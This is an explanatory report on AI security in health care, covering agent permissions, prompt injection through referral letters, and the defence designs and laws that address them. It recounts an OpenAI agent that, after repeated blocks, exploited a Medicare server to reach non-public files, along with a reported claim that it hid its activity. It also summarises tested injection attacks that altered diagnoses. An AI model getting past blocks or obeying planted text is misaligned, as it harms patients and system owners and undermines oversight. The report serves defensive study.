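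In the bleeding example, a letter assistant that can only write summaries would include the false history, and the cardiologist might question it. An assistant that can search records might look for more about the bleed and pull unrelated psychiatric notes into its context. One that can send messages might advise the man's GP to stop his blood thinner. One that can change orders might cancel the prescription itself, and the pharmacist or the man could be the first to notice.

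Conventional software also acts without human approval, for example when it sends appointment reminders, blocks dangerous prescriptions or forwards test results. But programmers chose each action and its conditions, so the hospital can list everything the software will do. An AI agent's model chooses the tool, the patient and the wording while it runs. The record system checks whether the agent's account has permission to make a request, but it can't check whether the request is justified. The agent could therefore take any action the account allows, including actions its designers didn't anticipate.

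Combinations of permissions matter as much as single ones. An agent that can read every record has no direct way to leak them if it can't send anything outside the hospital, and an agent that can send email can leak only what it can read, which might be a single referral letter. If one agent can both read every record and send email outside the hospital, an outsider who misleads it could obtain any record. Staff may grant the two permissions months apart, for good reasons, and not notice that together they create this risk.

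In the Imprivata survey covered by Bettelheim, 28% of health organisations already had AI agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Experts warned Bettelheim that agents with broad access to records, billing and communications could remove information, change passwords or modify doctors' orders, though they were not describing actual incidents. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), advises organisations to require approval for an agent's higher-risk actions, as discussed in the next section.

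Two public incidents show what automated tools have actually done with health data and health systems. Neither began with an attacker.

### A meeting agent in Ontario, 2024

On September 23, 2024, Otter's AI assistant joined an Ontario hospital's online hepatology rounds, where doctors discussed patients with liver disease. It transcribed the meeting and emailed a summary. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes how this happened, based on the hospital's account.

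The Otter account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. Contrary to hospital policy, he had used his personal email address for the meeting group, and the organiser never removed him from the invitation, so the meeting stayed in his personal calendar. When he installed Otter on his own device in September 2024, the tool found the link in the calendar and joined the meeting without notice. Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the physician himself had stopped attending the rounds by then.

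The email also gave access to the transcript, which included the seven patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. Of the 65 people on the distribution list, 53 told the hospital that they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

The hospital also told the physician to ask Otter to delete the recorded information, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office concluded that the hospital should have asked Otter directly. In its October 2025 response, more than a year after the meeting, the office still recommended that the hospital do so.

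Otter joined the meeting, transcribed it and emailed the participants, which is close to a fixed routine. Calling it an "agent" overstates what it did, since nothing in the commissioner's findings suggests that the model's reasoning led it to join. The tool had access to a calendar and could send email, two permissions that were harmless separately. The hospital had granted neither, because it had never approved the tool.

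The breach was possible because of an ordinary calendar mistake. A forgotten invitation gave a former employee a way into confidential meetings for about 15 months, though there is no sign that he used it. He then connected a tool that joined every meeting it could find, which led to the disclosure even though he had not chosen to attend. The privacy training he completed in 2021 and 2022 did not mention AI tools.

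### An OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal, 2026

The Australian incident involved an agent that chose its own steps. Services Australia, a government agency, runs a public website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on September 24 (*Press conference*, 2026) that OpenAI's researchers had used an internal model to look for information on public medicine spending. After repeated blocks, the agent tried other ways to get the information and gained access to files that were not public. It also wrote files to an internal server.

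Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare site at around four or five in the morning on June 19 (still June 18 in California). Albanese gave the date as June 18.

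OpenAI later explained in an email to Services Australia that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a password. The model used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create and read back a small test file. The flaw resembles SQL injection, since the server ran input as a command when it should have treated it as a request for data. A human hacker could have exploited it in the same way, and the attack didn't require any AI on the Medicare site.

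OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. Albanese said that nobody's personal information was believed to have been accessed, while investigations continued. Bettelheim reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, claimed the agent appeared to try to hide its activity. That claim doesn't appear in Albanese's opening statement or in the passages of OpenAI's email that Information Age quotes.

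*OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the number of systems involved at four. *OpenAI’s Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026) lists the Medicare portal, the Institute of Health and Welfare, Victoria's health department and a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, but says the model "interacted with" these websites. The agent failed to get the institute's non-public data, so not all four interactions were successful break-ins.

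OpenAI did not notify Services Australia of the incident until September 10, twelve weeks after it happened, although the company's security team had documented it by August 12 during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI sent the notice to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next day. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and apologised for both the access and its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to Australian lawmakers on October 6, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

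### What it means that nobody attacked

Hospitals often assess security by asking who might want to harm them and what those people can do. This approach would have missed both incidents, because the Ontario physician wanted notes of his meetings and OpenAI's researchers wanted an answer about health spending. With agents, the risk also depends on how many are running, what they can access, and how they respond when something blocks them, so it can rise even if the number of criminals doesn't.

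Such incidents are also hard to detect with methods designed to catch intruders. The Ontario hospital found out because Otter emailed the summary to everyone on the invitation. If the tool had sent it only to the account holder, the hospital might never have known. Services Australia found out because OpenAI told it. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that the government had well-designed and tested processes for malicious cyber activity, but they were not built to identify and respond to a novel incident of this kind. Staff were unsure how unusual the incident was, so the wider government did not consider its implications early on.

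The damage was probably limited because no attacker was involved. Otter sent the patients' details to people on a hospital meeting list, not to criminals. OpenAI's agent was looking for spending figures and had no reason to collect or sell patients' records. An attacker who took control of an agent through a planted instruction would direct it at the most valuable data. The two incidents show that automated tools can get into places where their owners never meant them to go, but both incidents are a poor guide to how bad a deliberate attack could be. The Medicare case is also weak evidence of how often a hospital's own agent would do something similar, because it involved an internal model with fewer safeguards than the products hospitals can buy.

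One could reasonably blame both incidents on conventional weaknesses. The hospital should have removed a former employee from its invitations, and Services Australia should have found the flaw in its server. The Australian government partly drew this conclusion. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that it ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems. Fixing such weaknesses also protects against human intruders.

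But large organisations always have some forgotten invitations and undiscovered flaws, and many never cause harm because nobody tries them. An agent can try many routes in minutes, at little cost, while working on an ordinary task, so agents will probably turn more of these small weaknesses into incidents. A health service can't avoid this risk just by refusing to buy AI, because other organisations' agents can still reach its systems. The Medicare portal was a conventional website, and the agent that broke into it belonged to a company across the Pacific.

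## Which ordinary safeguards still work, and what has to be added?

A second check at login would probably have stopped the Change Healthcare attackers, but it would not stop a malicious referral letter, because the clinic that sends the letter never logs in. A hospital that adds the letter assistant still needs all its conventional safeguards, though each leaves part of the new system unprotected.

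### Access control and encryption

Access control determines which accounts can open which records. It works well for AI if the hospital gives the assistant its own account with narrow permissions. An assistant that can't open psychiatric notes can't leak them, even if a letter it reads contains instructions to do so. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an agent never have more access than the person using it, and less where possible.

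Within those permissions, access control can't tell whether a request for the man's notes began with the cardiologist's question or with a planted sentence.

Developers can also undo access rules by accident when they connect a model. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested a medical application whose database had strict rules about who could see what, but the application copied records into data held by the user's browser to build the model's prompt. Any logged-in user with the right tool could read the copies or change them on their way to the server, and 59% of attacks that did so succeeded. Kearns closed this route by building the prompt on the server, an ordinary programming fix that didn't involve the model.

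Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read them. It protects a record on a stolen laptop or one sent over the internet. But a model normally needs readable text, so software decrypts the record first. Encryption can't stop a model with permission to read a record from revealing it in an answer. It also doesn't block a malicious letter, which can be encrypted and sent like any other.

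*Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Amanna and Shinde, 2025) addresses the risk that an intruder who controls a server, or a dishonest administrator, could copy data while they are decrypted in the server's memory. The paper proposes confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in main memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area. Before sending any data, a hospital can request cryptographic proof of which software the server is running.

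Confidential computing could make it safer to send records to an outside model provider. The need to decrypt records for processing is less specific to AI than the paper suggests, since conventional software usually has to do this too. Confidential computing does not stop an instruction planted in a letter, because the model reads the letter inside the protected area. Both authors work for Google Cloud, and the paper describes how to build the system on Google Cloud.

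### Input validation, logging, testing and backup

Input validation checks that data have the expected form before a program uses them. It can reject a date of birth in the future, an oversized file or a dose that isn't a number. It remains useful for forms, uploads and the requests that an agent sends to other software. It does little for free text, because a malicious letter can also have the expected form. Filters that search for injected instructions catch some attacks, but they miss false statements that read like clinical advice.

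Developers can make validation more effective by replacing free text with fixed fields. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to a chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor and later explains the doctor's diagnosis to the patient. If the summary can contain only set fields, such as a symptom from a list and a number of days, it cannot include an instruction. The patient can still report false symptoms, as they could to a doctor.

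Conventional logs record who opened which record and when. For an LLM, David C suggests that developers may also need to log its full input and output and every request it makes to a tool. Attackers will probably have to refine their wording, so a series of failed requests may reveal an attack before it works. In six of Kearns's tests, a model tried to use a forbidden tool, and the software blocked and logged the request. A hospital could use such entries to trace the document that caused the request. But if a letter only made the model change a diagnosis in the summary, the log would show no blocked request.

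In penetration testing, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. They can find exposed passwords and badly configured servers in an AI product as in any other, as HiddenLayer's examination of the AI scribe showed. Testing the model itself is harder because its output can vary between runs, so a planted instruction that fails in one test may work in the next.

Testers should therefore repeat each attack and report a rate. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If an attack has a 3% chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is

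0.97^100 ≈ 5%

If a hospital tries an attack 100 times and it fails every time, that is reasonable evidence that the attack works less than 3% of the time, but little evidence about a differently worded attack. The hospital also needs to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

Backups let a hospital recover from ransomware without paying for the key. Backups of an AI tool should include the standing instructions, the retrieval collection and any model that the hospital runs itself. They help less against false information that has built up slowly. If a misled assistant has been adding errors to notes since March, every backup since March contains some of them, and restoring an earlier copy would erase months of genuine records of care. A hospital's backup also can't restore a model that runs on an outside company's servers, so staff need a practised way of working without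 it.

### Why a learned flaw has no patch

Hospitals still have to patch the software around a model, including the program that opens PDFs and the servers that run the assistant. A programmer can fix a faulty line in this software without changing the rest of the program.

If, however, the assistant follows an instruction in a letter's footnote, the vendor can add a warning to the standing instructions, put a filter in front of the model, or train the model on similar footnotes. Each may make the attack less likely to work again, but none guarantees that a reworded version will fail. Further training also changes many of the model's parameters at once, which may alter summaries of letters without footnotes, so the hospital then has to test the whole tool again.

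A hospital using a vendor's product usually can't make these changes itself, but it can switch off a feature, withdraw a permission, or return to an older model if the vendor still offers one. These steps can limit the damage while the vendor works on the model, and withdrawing a permission takes effect at once.

Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with cryptography, where designers can sometimes prove that a method is secure. A typical proof shows that anyone who broke the encryption could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible to solve. If that belief is correct, the proof covers every attack of the defined kind, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but it doesn't cover programming mistakes or stolen keys.

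Widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, partly because it is hard to define what the model must never do. A cryptographer can define failure exactly, for example as an attacker telling two encrypted messages apart more often than by guessing. In a referral letter, "stop the blood thinner" might be a request to the cardiologist, a report of what another doctor said, or an attempt to manipulate the AI assistant. Which it is depends on the meaning of the letter and sometimes on the sender's honesty. The certificates available for image classifiers avoid this difficulty by covering only small changes to the pixels.

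### Limiting what a misled model can do

Developers can still get firm guarantees from the ordinary software around the model. David C recommends that an LLM have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. This rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

Under this rule, the assistant couldn't open the hospital's records while reading the outside clinic's letter, because the clinic can't open them. That would prevent a leak, but the assistant could no longer tell the cardiologist where the letter and the record disagree, which is one of its main uses.

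The hospital could recover much of this function by dividing the work. One model reads the letter without access to the record or any tools, and fills in a form with each medicine and dose. A conventional program accepts only names from the hospital's drug list and numbers for the doses. It then compares the form with the record and shows the cardiologist the differences beside the original letter. A malicious letter could still make the model enter a false dose, but it couldn't make the model retrieve an old psychiatric note. The cardiologist would lose details that don't fit the form, such as a remark that the man is afraid of blood thinners because of his brother's bleed.

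Fixed checks outside the model can limit actions in the same way. If the assistant sends replies, software can restrict them to the address already on file for the referring clinic. It can also refuse any dose above a set maximum. These rules hold even when the letter has misled the model. They can't determine whether this patient needs the drug, so a harmful order within the permitted range would get through.

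Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The table applies these designs to the referral letter.

| Design | How it could handle the letter | What a malicious letter could still do | What the hospital gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a short list, such as "offer an appointment" or "ask for a missing test" | Get the wrong item from the list | Any request that the list doesn't cover |
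| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its steps from the cardiologist's request before it reads the letter | Change the wording of the summary or of a planned message | Steps that only the letter could suggest |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each letter and returns "urgent" or "routine"; software sorts the results | Get itself marked urgent, without affecting how the models read other letters | Detail beyond the fixed answers |
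| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never reads the letter; another reads it but has no tools | Put false content into text that software passes on | A planner that can react to what the letter says |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a small program from the cardiologist's request, and software runs it | Supply false data to the program | Speed and some flexibility |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the letter from the context once the model has extracted what it needs | Put false values among the extracted details | Anything the extraction left out |

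CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the main example of the code-then-execute design. Suppose the cardiologist asks the assistant to list the test results missing from the letter and request them from the clinic. A model turns that request into a program before any model has read the letter. To extract information from the letter, the program calls a second model that has no tools. The software also tracks where each piece of data came from and where it may go. If part of a psychiatric note ended up in the message to the clinic, the software could block the message.

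This prevents the letter from adding new steps or sending protected data elsewhere, if the developers have written the right rules. It doesn't guarantee that the list of missing results is correct. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about an assistant that emails a user's schedule to their boss. Text planted in the calendar can change the email's content but not its recipient.

The protection also makes agents less useful. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in the agent's success at ordinary tasks. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that an agent using CaMeL takes ten to a hundred times as long as an undefended one. An answer that normally takes ten seconds would then take about two to 17 minutes. A hospital could accept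 that delay for summaries prepared overnight, but not for questions during an appointment.

Some tasks don't fit these designs because the next step depends on what the agent reads. The agent in Armitage's example, which processes a practice's letters and arranges tests, can't plan the tests until it has read the letters. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most defences can't support such tasks, and that 33 of the 41 it reviewed need extra computing. A practice could let the agent choose from a short list of tests and have a doctor approve each one, but the agent would then save the doctor less time.

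### A medical application before and after a redesign

Kearns's June 2026 study measured how much this kind of separation protects an application that writes hospital reports, including reports on possible Covid-19 cases. In the original design, one agent had every tool and all the data. In the safer design, four agents shared the work, each with only the data and tools it needed. Software blocked any tool that wasn't on an agent's list, built the prompts on the server and screened incoming text for injections.

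Kearns used invented patient records to generate 800 reports with five small commercial models and make 500 attack attempts. The table covers the attacks that planted text in the patient's record or in a document the application retrieved.

| What the attacker wanted | Success, original design | Success, safer design |
|---|---|---|
| Make an agent use a tool improperly | 28% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 40% | 0% |
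| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 13% | 4% |
| Change the diagnosis through a retrieved document | 48% | 20% |
| Change the diagnosis through the patient's record | 77% | 73% |

No attack on the safer design revealed a patient's record. Of the 35 attacks that succeeded, three disclosed technical information, such as the application's standing instructions, but the other 32 changed the Covid-19 result. Two planted notes that imitated a doctor's instruction to report a particular probability worked on all five models in both designs.

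The agent that writes the report has to read the patient's notes and state a diagnosis. An attacker who wants to change the diagnosis therefore needs no extra tool or permission, so restricting the agent's tools and permissions does not prevent the attack. This may be the most dangerous attack for patients, because the altered report looks like any other.

After the redesign, the share of ordinary reports that met all of Kearns's accuracy criteria rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, perhaps because each agent had a simpler task. The typical report took between 5 and 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and the type of report. For four of the five models, the cost per report rose by no more than 20%.

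The study probably overstates how much a well-built application would gain, because the original design was unusually weak. Kearns also wrote the attacks, ran each one only once per model and design, judged the results alone, and did not adapt any attack to the finished defences. The finding that a weakness remained is easier to trust, because it agrees with what Sakib and colleagues found when they planted false specialist notes.

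Kearns suggests keeping important clinical values away from the LLM. In the Covid-19 reports, a conventional program could insert the X-ray classifier's result after the LLM finishes writing, then flag any sentence that contradicts it. The letter assistant could likewise insert the medicines list directly from the hospital's record. Kearns has not tested this, and it works only for values that have a trusted source. If a letter falsely reports a bleed at another hospital, the cardiologist's own hospital may have no record to check it against.

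### Human approval and its limits

ASD advises requiring approval for higher-risk actions. Under this rule, if the letter assistant proposes stopping a blood thinner, the prescription doesn't change until the cardiologist agrees. This gives someone with medical knowledge a chance to notice that the request makes no sense.

Human approval works less well when reviewers have many actions to approve. Suppose a doctor reviews 120 proposed actions a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. The doctor will see a malicious action about every 83 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that people annoyed by the requests stop reading them. They also cite research in which experts often ignored good advice from software while lay people relied on it too much.

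A reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the misled model. If the assistant writes "stop because of previous serious bleed", the explanation may be as false as the proposal. The approval screen should show the sentence in the letter that supports the proposal, the letter's sender, and whether that sentence matches the hospital's record. Ordinary software can supply the sender and the record without using the model.

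Hospitals can require a doctor's approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or that send data outside, and let fixed rules handle the rest. The doctor then sees perhaps five requests a day and can read each one properly. This makes the agent safer but reduces automation, which is usually the reason the hospital bought it.

### What the law requires in December 2026

American hospitals and their business associates must follow the HIPAA Security Rule, which HHS last updated in 2013. The rule applies to patient data in any software, so it covers AI tools without naming them. In a proposed revision, the *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), HHS explains that the existing rule protects patient data in the training sets and models that a hospital maintains. A hospital that wants to use an AI tool should include the tool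 in its risk analysis and consider how much patient data the tool can access, who receives the data and who receives the output.

The revision would go further by requiring hospitals to keep a written inventory of AI software that handles patient data, use multi-factor authentication, segment their networks, run penetration tests and promptly patch serious flaws. They would also need written confirmation that their business associates have the required technical safeguards. Crowell & Moring's *OCR Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Modernize the HIPAA Security Rule* adds that they would need written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours. These measures address the weaknesses behind the Change Healthcare attack. None of them would stop a model from following an instruction in a letter, though a careful risk analysis might lead a hospital to limit the model's permissions.

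None of the proposed changes is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the target date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists the rule among its long-term actions. The law firm suspects that only the less controversial parts of the proposal will survive. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms that the current rule remains in effect in the meantime.

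The proposal also leaves some technical requirements open. The EHR Association, the trade group for makers of electronic health records, complains in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposal calls for encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. Regulators have a reason not to name a standard, since it can go out of date, but hospitals then have to guess what is enough. Guessing is harder for AI, where accepted methods are newer.

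The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device, such as software that detects disease on a scan. Since 2023, American law has required makers of new internet-capable devices to show how they will find and fix security flaws and to list the software components they use. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance explains what evidence the agency expects, and its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices adds threats such as data poisoning and inputs crafted to mislead a model. Unlike the law, the guidance doesn't bind manufacturers. An assistant that only summarises letters may not count as a medical device, in which case none of this would apply.

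Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names the attacks more directly, requiring high-risk AI systems to have appropriate protection against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It sets no maximum attack success rate, so what counts as "appropriate" will depend largely on technical standards and how regulators interpret them.

These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices. A tool that drafts notes or summaries may again fall outside both groups.

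The closest thing to a common baseline for such tools is a voluntary standard. ETSI, a European standards body, published TS 104 223 in 2025 and has since turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement, and David C uses the original version as the basis for the NCSC's advice on prompt injection. A hospital can make the standard binding on a vendor by writing it into the contract.

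### What a security certificate covers

HiddenLayer argues that the major certifications, several of which the AI scribe's vendor held, require no AI-specific protection. This is broadly true of the general certificates that software vendors show hospitals.

For a SOC 2 report, an auditor examines whether a company's controls meet general criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for other areas such as privacy. ISO/IEC 27001 certification shows that a company has a system for identifying and managing its security risks. Neither specifically requires testing for prompt injection. An auditor could ask about it as part of the company's risk assessment, but a vendor that had never considered it could still pass. There is also no official HIPAA certificate, and HHS doesn't recognise private ones as proof that a company complies.

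Some certificates do cover AI. HITRUST, whose general certificate is common in American health care, has offered a separate one for AI security since late 2024. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, although Kearns points out that it gives developers few specific controls to build. The US government's certification programme for health record software is becoming less demanding. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that HHS expects its October changes to save $1.5 billion in compliance costs.

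A general certificate has some value for an AI product, because a good audit should examine conventional flaws like those at the scribe's vendor, such as access to passwords and unchecked text. But the auditor may look at only part of the company or a sample of its controls. A hospital should ask which product the certificate covers, whether anyone has attacked that product with malicious documents, and what the model could reach when an attack succeeded.

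## Are AI systems attacked more in practice, or only in experiments?

Most of the attacks described so far were experiments by researchers, either in laboratories or on products they were testing. Whether AI systems are also in more danger than conventional systems in practice depends on three claims that people often treat as one: that AI systems give attackers more ways in, that those ways in are easier to use, and that the attacks do more harm.

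A working demonstration is enough to show that AI systems give attackers more ways in. A letter from an outside clinic can change what a hospital's AI assistant writes, but it can't change how a document store behaves. To show that the new ways in are also easier to use, researchers would have to compare the effort they take and how often they succeed with the same measures for older methods, such as stealing a password. Laboratory success rates are only part of that comparison.

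Testing the claim about harm requires counts of real incidents, adjusted for how many systems are in use and how long they have been running. If a hospital has used an AI scribe for six months and a record system for 20 years, attackers have had far less time to attack the scribe.

### Large breaches from 2024 to 2026

In the United States, organisations covered by HIPAA must report breaches of patient data to HHS unless proper encryption kept the data unreadable. HHS lists every breach affecting 500 or more people on a public website. The HHS report to Congress covers 2024, and the figures for 2025 and 2026 come from companies and trade publications that counted the entries on that website.

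| Period | Large breaches | People affected | Due to hacking | Role of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 663 | 242.9 million | 81% | Filed 16% of reports |
| 2025 | About 4% fewer than in 2024 | About 63 million | Not available | Not available |
| 2026, to about June | 189 | More than 19 million | 92% | Involved in 43% of breaches |

The 2025 figures are the least certain. In late December, HHS's list showed just over 35 million people affected, but the department was still catching up after a 43-day government shutdown, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *10 biggest healthcare data breaches of 2025*. 24x7 (2026) reports a later count of 63 million by the security company Bridewell. Security Magazine's *Top 20 Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025* (2026) is the source for the 4.3% fall in the number of breaches, and it cautions that the fall may not last. If the fall is measured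 from the 742 reports HHS received in 2024, some of which were about earlier breaches, there were about 710 in 2025.

If the Change Healthcare breach is excluded, it isn't clear whether 2025 was a better year than 2024. Bridewell puts the 2024 total at 289 million people and HHS puts it at 243 million, perhaps because one count goes by the date of the report and the other by the date of the breach. Without Change Healthcare, those totals fall to about 97 million and 51 million, and the 2025 total of 63 million is between them.

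Shortly before the middle of 2026, TechTarget's *Biggest healthcare data breaches reported to OCR in 2026, so far* (2026) counted more than 19 million people affected that year. Paubox's *More than 19M affected by healthcare data breaches in 2026 so far* (2026) attributes 173 of the 189 breaches to hacking. These totals will probably rise. The HIPAA Journal notes that nine of the breaches reported in June had totals of 500 or 501, which are often placeholders like the one in Change Healthcare's first filing. Kovacs's *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million* (2026) reported that in October the count for the attack on Oracle Health's old Cerner systems reached nearly 20 million people, far more than earlier filings had suggested. The mid-year count for all breaches combined was about the same.

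The table's two figures for suppliers' share of breaches, 16% and 43%, measure different things, so they don't show that the share rose. The 16% covers reports that suppliers filed themselves. The 43%, from *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches* (Rosanes, 2026), covers breaches that involved a supplier, even if a hospital or clinic filed the report. One provider's report in June, for example, concerned a hacked server at its supplier. The number of people affected is a better guide to how much suppliers matter. In 2024, suppliers filed 16% of reports, but those reports covered 85% of victims, mostly because of the attack on Change Healthcare. Without that attack, suppliers' share of victims was about 29%.

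No official figure exists for ransomware's share of breaches, because HHS's reporting form includes it under hacking. HIPAA Journal (2026) found that 14 of the 15 largest breaches reported in April 2026 were hacking incidents, but only two were confirmed ransomware attacks. The true number may be higher, since a victim can report a hack without mentioning a ransom. Ransomware looks far more important when measured by people affected, as the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare alone accounts for 79% of the people in HHS's 2024 total.

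### AI incidents recorded in health care

The known AI incidents in health care are few by comparison, and most of them began with staff.

| Kind of incident | Known cases in health care | Patients known to be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Staff misuse or mistakes | Uploads at Johns Hopkins Bayview, Weill Cornell, Loma Linda and two Washington State facilities; the Otter meeting assistant in Ontario | About 3,200, without Weill Cornell and Loma Linda, whose numbers are not public |
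| Ordinary weakness at an AI company | Phishing attack on Xsolis | 1.4 million |
| Attack on the model itself | None by criminals; HiddenLayer's researchers demonstrated one on an AI scribe | None |

The Xsolis breach was large enough to affect the national figures, but the company's use of AI played no known part in it. The AI scribe is harder to classify, because the researchers got in through the model but ordinary flaws exposed the passwords. The Medicare case in Australia doesn't fit the table, because the AI agent was the intruder.

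In November 2025, Amanna and Shinde wrote that nobody had publicly documented a large health care data breach caused directly by an exploit specific to generative AI. None of the cases in the table that were made public since then contradicts this, though an unlisted case could exist. The statement covers only large data breaches, so a planted sentence that changed one patient's treatment would not count. Amanna and Shinde attribute the lack of cases to how new these systems are in clinical use, which is a reason to expect few attacks so far regardless of the risk.

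Outside health care, the record is similar. Researchers keep finding serious flaws in AI products, and the companies fix them, usually with no sign that criminals have exploited them. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) describes a flaw in a Google service for building customer chatbots that could have let attackers take over conversations and ask users for sensitive information. In late 2025, Noma Labs disclosed a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise that could leak a company's email, calendar and documents through indirect prompt injection, without an employee clicking on anything. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes this flaw as having led to harm, but its summary names no victim. Counting entries in such databases as attacks will overstate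 how often attacks happen.

### Why an attack on a model might go uncounted

HHS asks organisations to assign each breach one of five causes: hacking, unauthorised access or disclosure, theft, loss, or improper disposal. If an attacker used a planted instruction to steal records, the hospital would report it as hacking, and the statistics would not distinguish it from an attack that used a stolen password. An upload to a public chatbot would probably count as unauthorised disclosure. If it involved fewer than 500 patients, as at the Washington State facilities, it would be one of about 74,000 small breaches a year, most of which involve paper records.

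Some attacks wouldn't be reportable. HIPAA defines a breach as accessing, using or disclosing patient data in a way that the privacy rule doesn't permit and that compromises the data's security or privacy. Suppose a malicious letter makes the assistant add a false history of bleeding to the 71-year-old man's summary, but nobody outside the hospital sees his data. The hospital would probably have no breach to report to HHS, even if he missed a treatment he needed.

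The hospital might not notice the attack either. Amanna and Shinde note that it is very hard to prove from conventional logs that a document manipulated an AI system. Many organisations also make poor use of the logs they have. In its 2024 investigations, HHS found some that never reviewed system activity and others that reviewed it only after a breach.

Even when an organisation reports a breach, the public may not learn how it happened. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) counted 1,969 breaches across all industries in the first half of the year, and in 34% of them the cause was not disclosed.

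For these reasons, some attacks may have gone uncounted, but that isn't evidence that any did. Large thefts of records are less likely to stay hidden, because the criminals usually try to sell the records or demand a ransom, though their method may never become known. An attacker who changes a diagnosis may want nobody to find out. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence that large thefts through medical AI are rare than that tampering is rare.

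A simple model shows how much depends on detection. Suppose *N* hospitals use an AI assistant for a year, each suffers attacks at an average rate of *r* per year, and a share *d* of attacks becomes public. If attacks are independent, the chance that none becomes public is

e^(−*N* × *r* × *d*)

This falls to 5% when *N* × *r* × *d* is about 3. With 1,000 hospitals and perfect detection, a year with no reported attacks would be reasonable evidence that there were fewer than three. If only one attack in ten became public, it would be reasonable evidence only that there were fewer than about 30. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real detection rate.

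### An attack tree for a health care assistant

Without incident data, analysts can still work out how an attack might proceed and estimate how hard each step would be. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) did this in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* for a hypothetical assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. The assistant consists of a web application, an LLM, a connection to patient records, outside tools such as a translator, and an orchestrator (software that passes tasks between the other parts).

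The paper has an attack tree for each of three goals an attacker might have: interfering with medical care, leaking patient records, and cutting off access to them. The goal is at the top, and the branches below it are different ways to reach it. In each branch, the attacker first gains a foothold, for example by stealing a clinician's login, and then uses it, for example by sending the model a malicious prompt.

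To score each step, they used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 that security teams use to rate software flaws. Part of the score measures how easy an attack is. It depends on whether the attacker can work over a network, how complex the attack is, what access it requires, and whether a user has to do something:

Ease = 8.22 × network access × complexity × access required × user action

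Each factor has a fixed set of values. For an attack that is easy in every respect, the result is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

When the attacker has several options, the tree uses the easiest one. When two stages must both succeed, it uses the harder one. The researchers then added 3.60 for the severity of the outcome, giving 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

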